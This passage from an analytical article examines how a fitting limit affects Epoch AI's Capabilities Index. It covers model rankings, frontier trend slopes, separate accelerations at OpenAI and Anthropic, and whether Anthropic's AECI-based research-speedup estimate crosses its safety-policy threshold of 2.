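| 72% | one | 55% | 82% |
| 72% | three | 36% | 91% |
| 99% | one | 97% | 99.6% |
| 99% | three | 92% | 99.9% |

A 99% probability that one model is ahead of another stays above 90% under all three limits, but a 72% probability can fall to 36%, which would make the other model more likely to be ahead. In that case, averaging over the three limits gives 66%, which is close to 72% even though the individual probabilities range from 36% to 91%.

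The table probably exaggerates the effect for Astra and Opus 5.5, since both should have many more than four other scores. If both have perfect scores on the same benchmark, their estimates also tend to move together, so the gap between them changes less. Even so, a probability of 72% is too low to settle which model ranks higher.

Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over Astra is less likely to be reversed, because it is larger than any shift in these examples. A change of 1.5 points could still shorten the lead from about four months to three, or lengthen it to five and a half.

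GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released later in November, is roughly level with Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so the limit could determine which ranks first. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Models further down the ranking are closer together. In the 1 September data, seven models from four companies scored between 155.9 and 156.5. If the new fit leaves models this close together, a shift of 0.7 points could move one of the seven past the other six.

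### The frontier trend

Epoch AI's figures of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models also come from the least-squares fit, so the clipping limit has almost no effect on them. Epoch AI drew one straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another through the 10 non-reasoning models that did. Estimates from Bayesian scores could depend on the limit, but only if it affects some models more than others.

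An error of the same size in every model's score would leave both slopes unchanged. Such an error couldn't appear in the published scores, because the two anchor models fix the scale. Stretching the whole scale would change both slopes by the same percentage without changing their ratio. Only the ratio matters here, because Epoch AI considers absolute slopes meaningless and treats only relative changes as signs of faster or slower progress.

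An error in the newest models alone would tilt the line. If a model's score moves by d points, the slope of a least-squares line changes by

d × (t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date, and the sum covers all the models on the line. Models near the middle of the period barely affect the slope, while those at either end affect it most.

Applied to Epoch's 13 reasoning models, the formula gives these results:

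- Raising only the newest, Claude Fable 5, by 3 points increases the slope from 14.2 to 14.9 points a year.
- Raising all four models from 2026 by 3 points increases it to 16.2.
- Leaving those four out reduces it to 13.1.

The slope would fall to the earlier rate only if all four were more than 11 points too high, so the finding that progress sped up holds under any plausible shift. Evidence from outside the index also supports it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's time horizon.

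The date of the change is less certain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated it to April 2024 for the index and October 2024 for METR's time horizon.

It is less clear whether Fable 5.2 is an outlier. Bogaart and colleagues wrote that it scored higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted. Epoch's published trend line is at about 168 on the day Anthropic released the model, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. But that interval comes from the old fit, while Fable 5.2's score of 174 comes from the new one. Epoch would have to refit the line to Bayesian scores to show whether the model falls inside the interval, and a shift of less than a point could then determine the answer.

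### Separate accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the trend for the whole industry obscures two separate accelerations. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put its models at the frontier, so the industry's trend followed OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Before its acceleration, Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI had before its own, and afterward Anthropic caught up.

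Anthropic's acceleration may have come from getting the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI did. Many people instead attribute it to coding agents helping with AI research. Nostalgebraist finds this odd, because nobody explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, and because the frontier did not speed up twice to reach four times its original pace.

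A trend for one company uses fewer models over a shorter period than the industry trend, so a change in one model's score affects it more. In Epoch's September data, the Anthropic models that set a company record between February 2024 and September 2025 improved by 13 points a year. The five that did so between November 2025 and June 2026 improved by 18.5 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. Lowering or raising the score of the last of these, Fable 5, by 3 points changes this ratio to 1.2 or 1.6. The same shift changes the slope for the whole industry by only 0.7 points a year.

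Nostalgebraist could also use later models, which should make the estimate steadier, but called the data sparse and noisy. The size of Anthropic's acceleration is therefore sensitive to errors in the newest scores. The argument about its cause depends more on when the acceleration began, and a difference of a few points wouldn't move that from late 2025 back to 2024. The index can't show whether reinforcement learning or coding agents caused the acceleration, whatever limit is used.

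### Anthropic's own version

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, often called AECI. According to a third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced it in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. AECI builds on Epoch's implementation of the Rosetta Stone method and combines outside benchmarks with internal ones.

METR used AECI in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for a Haiku model (the document Anthropic publishes alongside a new model) implied progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, and that adding recent internal models raised this to about 1.9. METR's overall estimate was roughly 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3, based mostly on evidence omitted from the public version of its report.

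The exact multiple matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to cross it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

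Other lines also fit the AECI data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. METR's recent trend was 29 points a year. If that slope were measured between two models a year apart, a 3-point error in the later model's score would change it by about a tenth, enough to turn a ratio of 1.9 into 1.7 or 2.1.

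This calculation shows only that a ratio so close to a threshold is sensitive to small errors of any kind. Findings about clipping in Epoch's fit apply to AECI only if Anthropic uses the same beta likelihood and the same limit. Anthropic introduced AECI while Epoch still used least squares, so AECI probably started with a fit in which clipping hardly mattered, though Anthropic may have changed its method since. The findings also apply to the "OpenAI ECI", a measure in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), only if OpenAI uses that likelihood and limit.

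### Wide gaps and task lengths

The best closed models would still lead open-weight models, which anyone can download, if the gap between them shifted by a few points. In Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, the best open-weight model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, scored 145.3, nearly 9 points below Gemini 3 Pro. At 14 points a year, that gap is between seven and eight months of progress. A 3-point shift could make it five months or ten.

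Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers tune open-weight models more aggressively to benchmarks. If they do, the true gap is wider than the measured one. If this tuning also produces surprising perfect scores, a limit closer to 1 would hide more of the gap.

Small shifts in ECI look larger when converted into the length of task a model can complete. If 5 points correspond to a doubling, as they roughly did when the index launched, a 3-point shift multiplies the task length by about 1.5. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises such conversions for a much larger discrepancy. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the lengths estimated from ECI were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is far more than a different clipping limit could explain.
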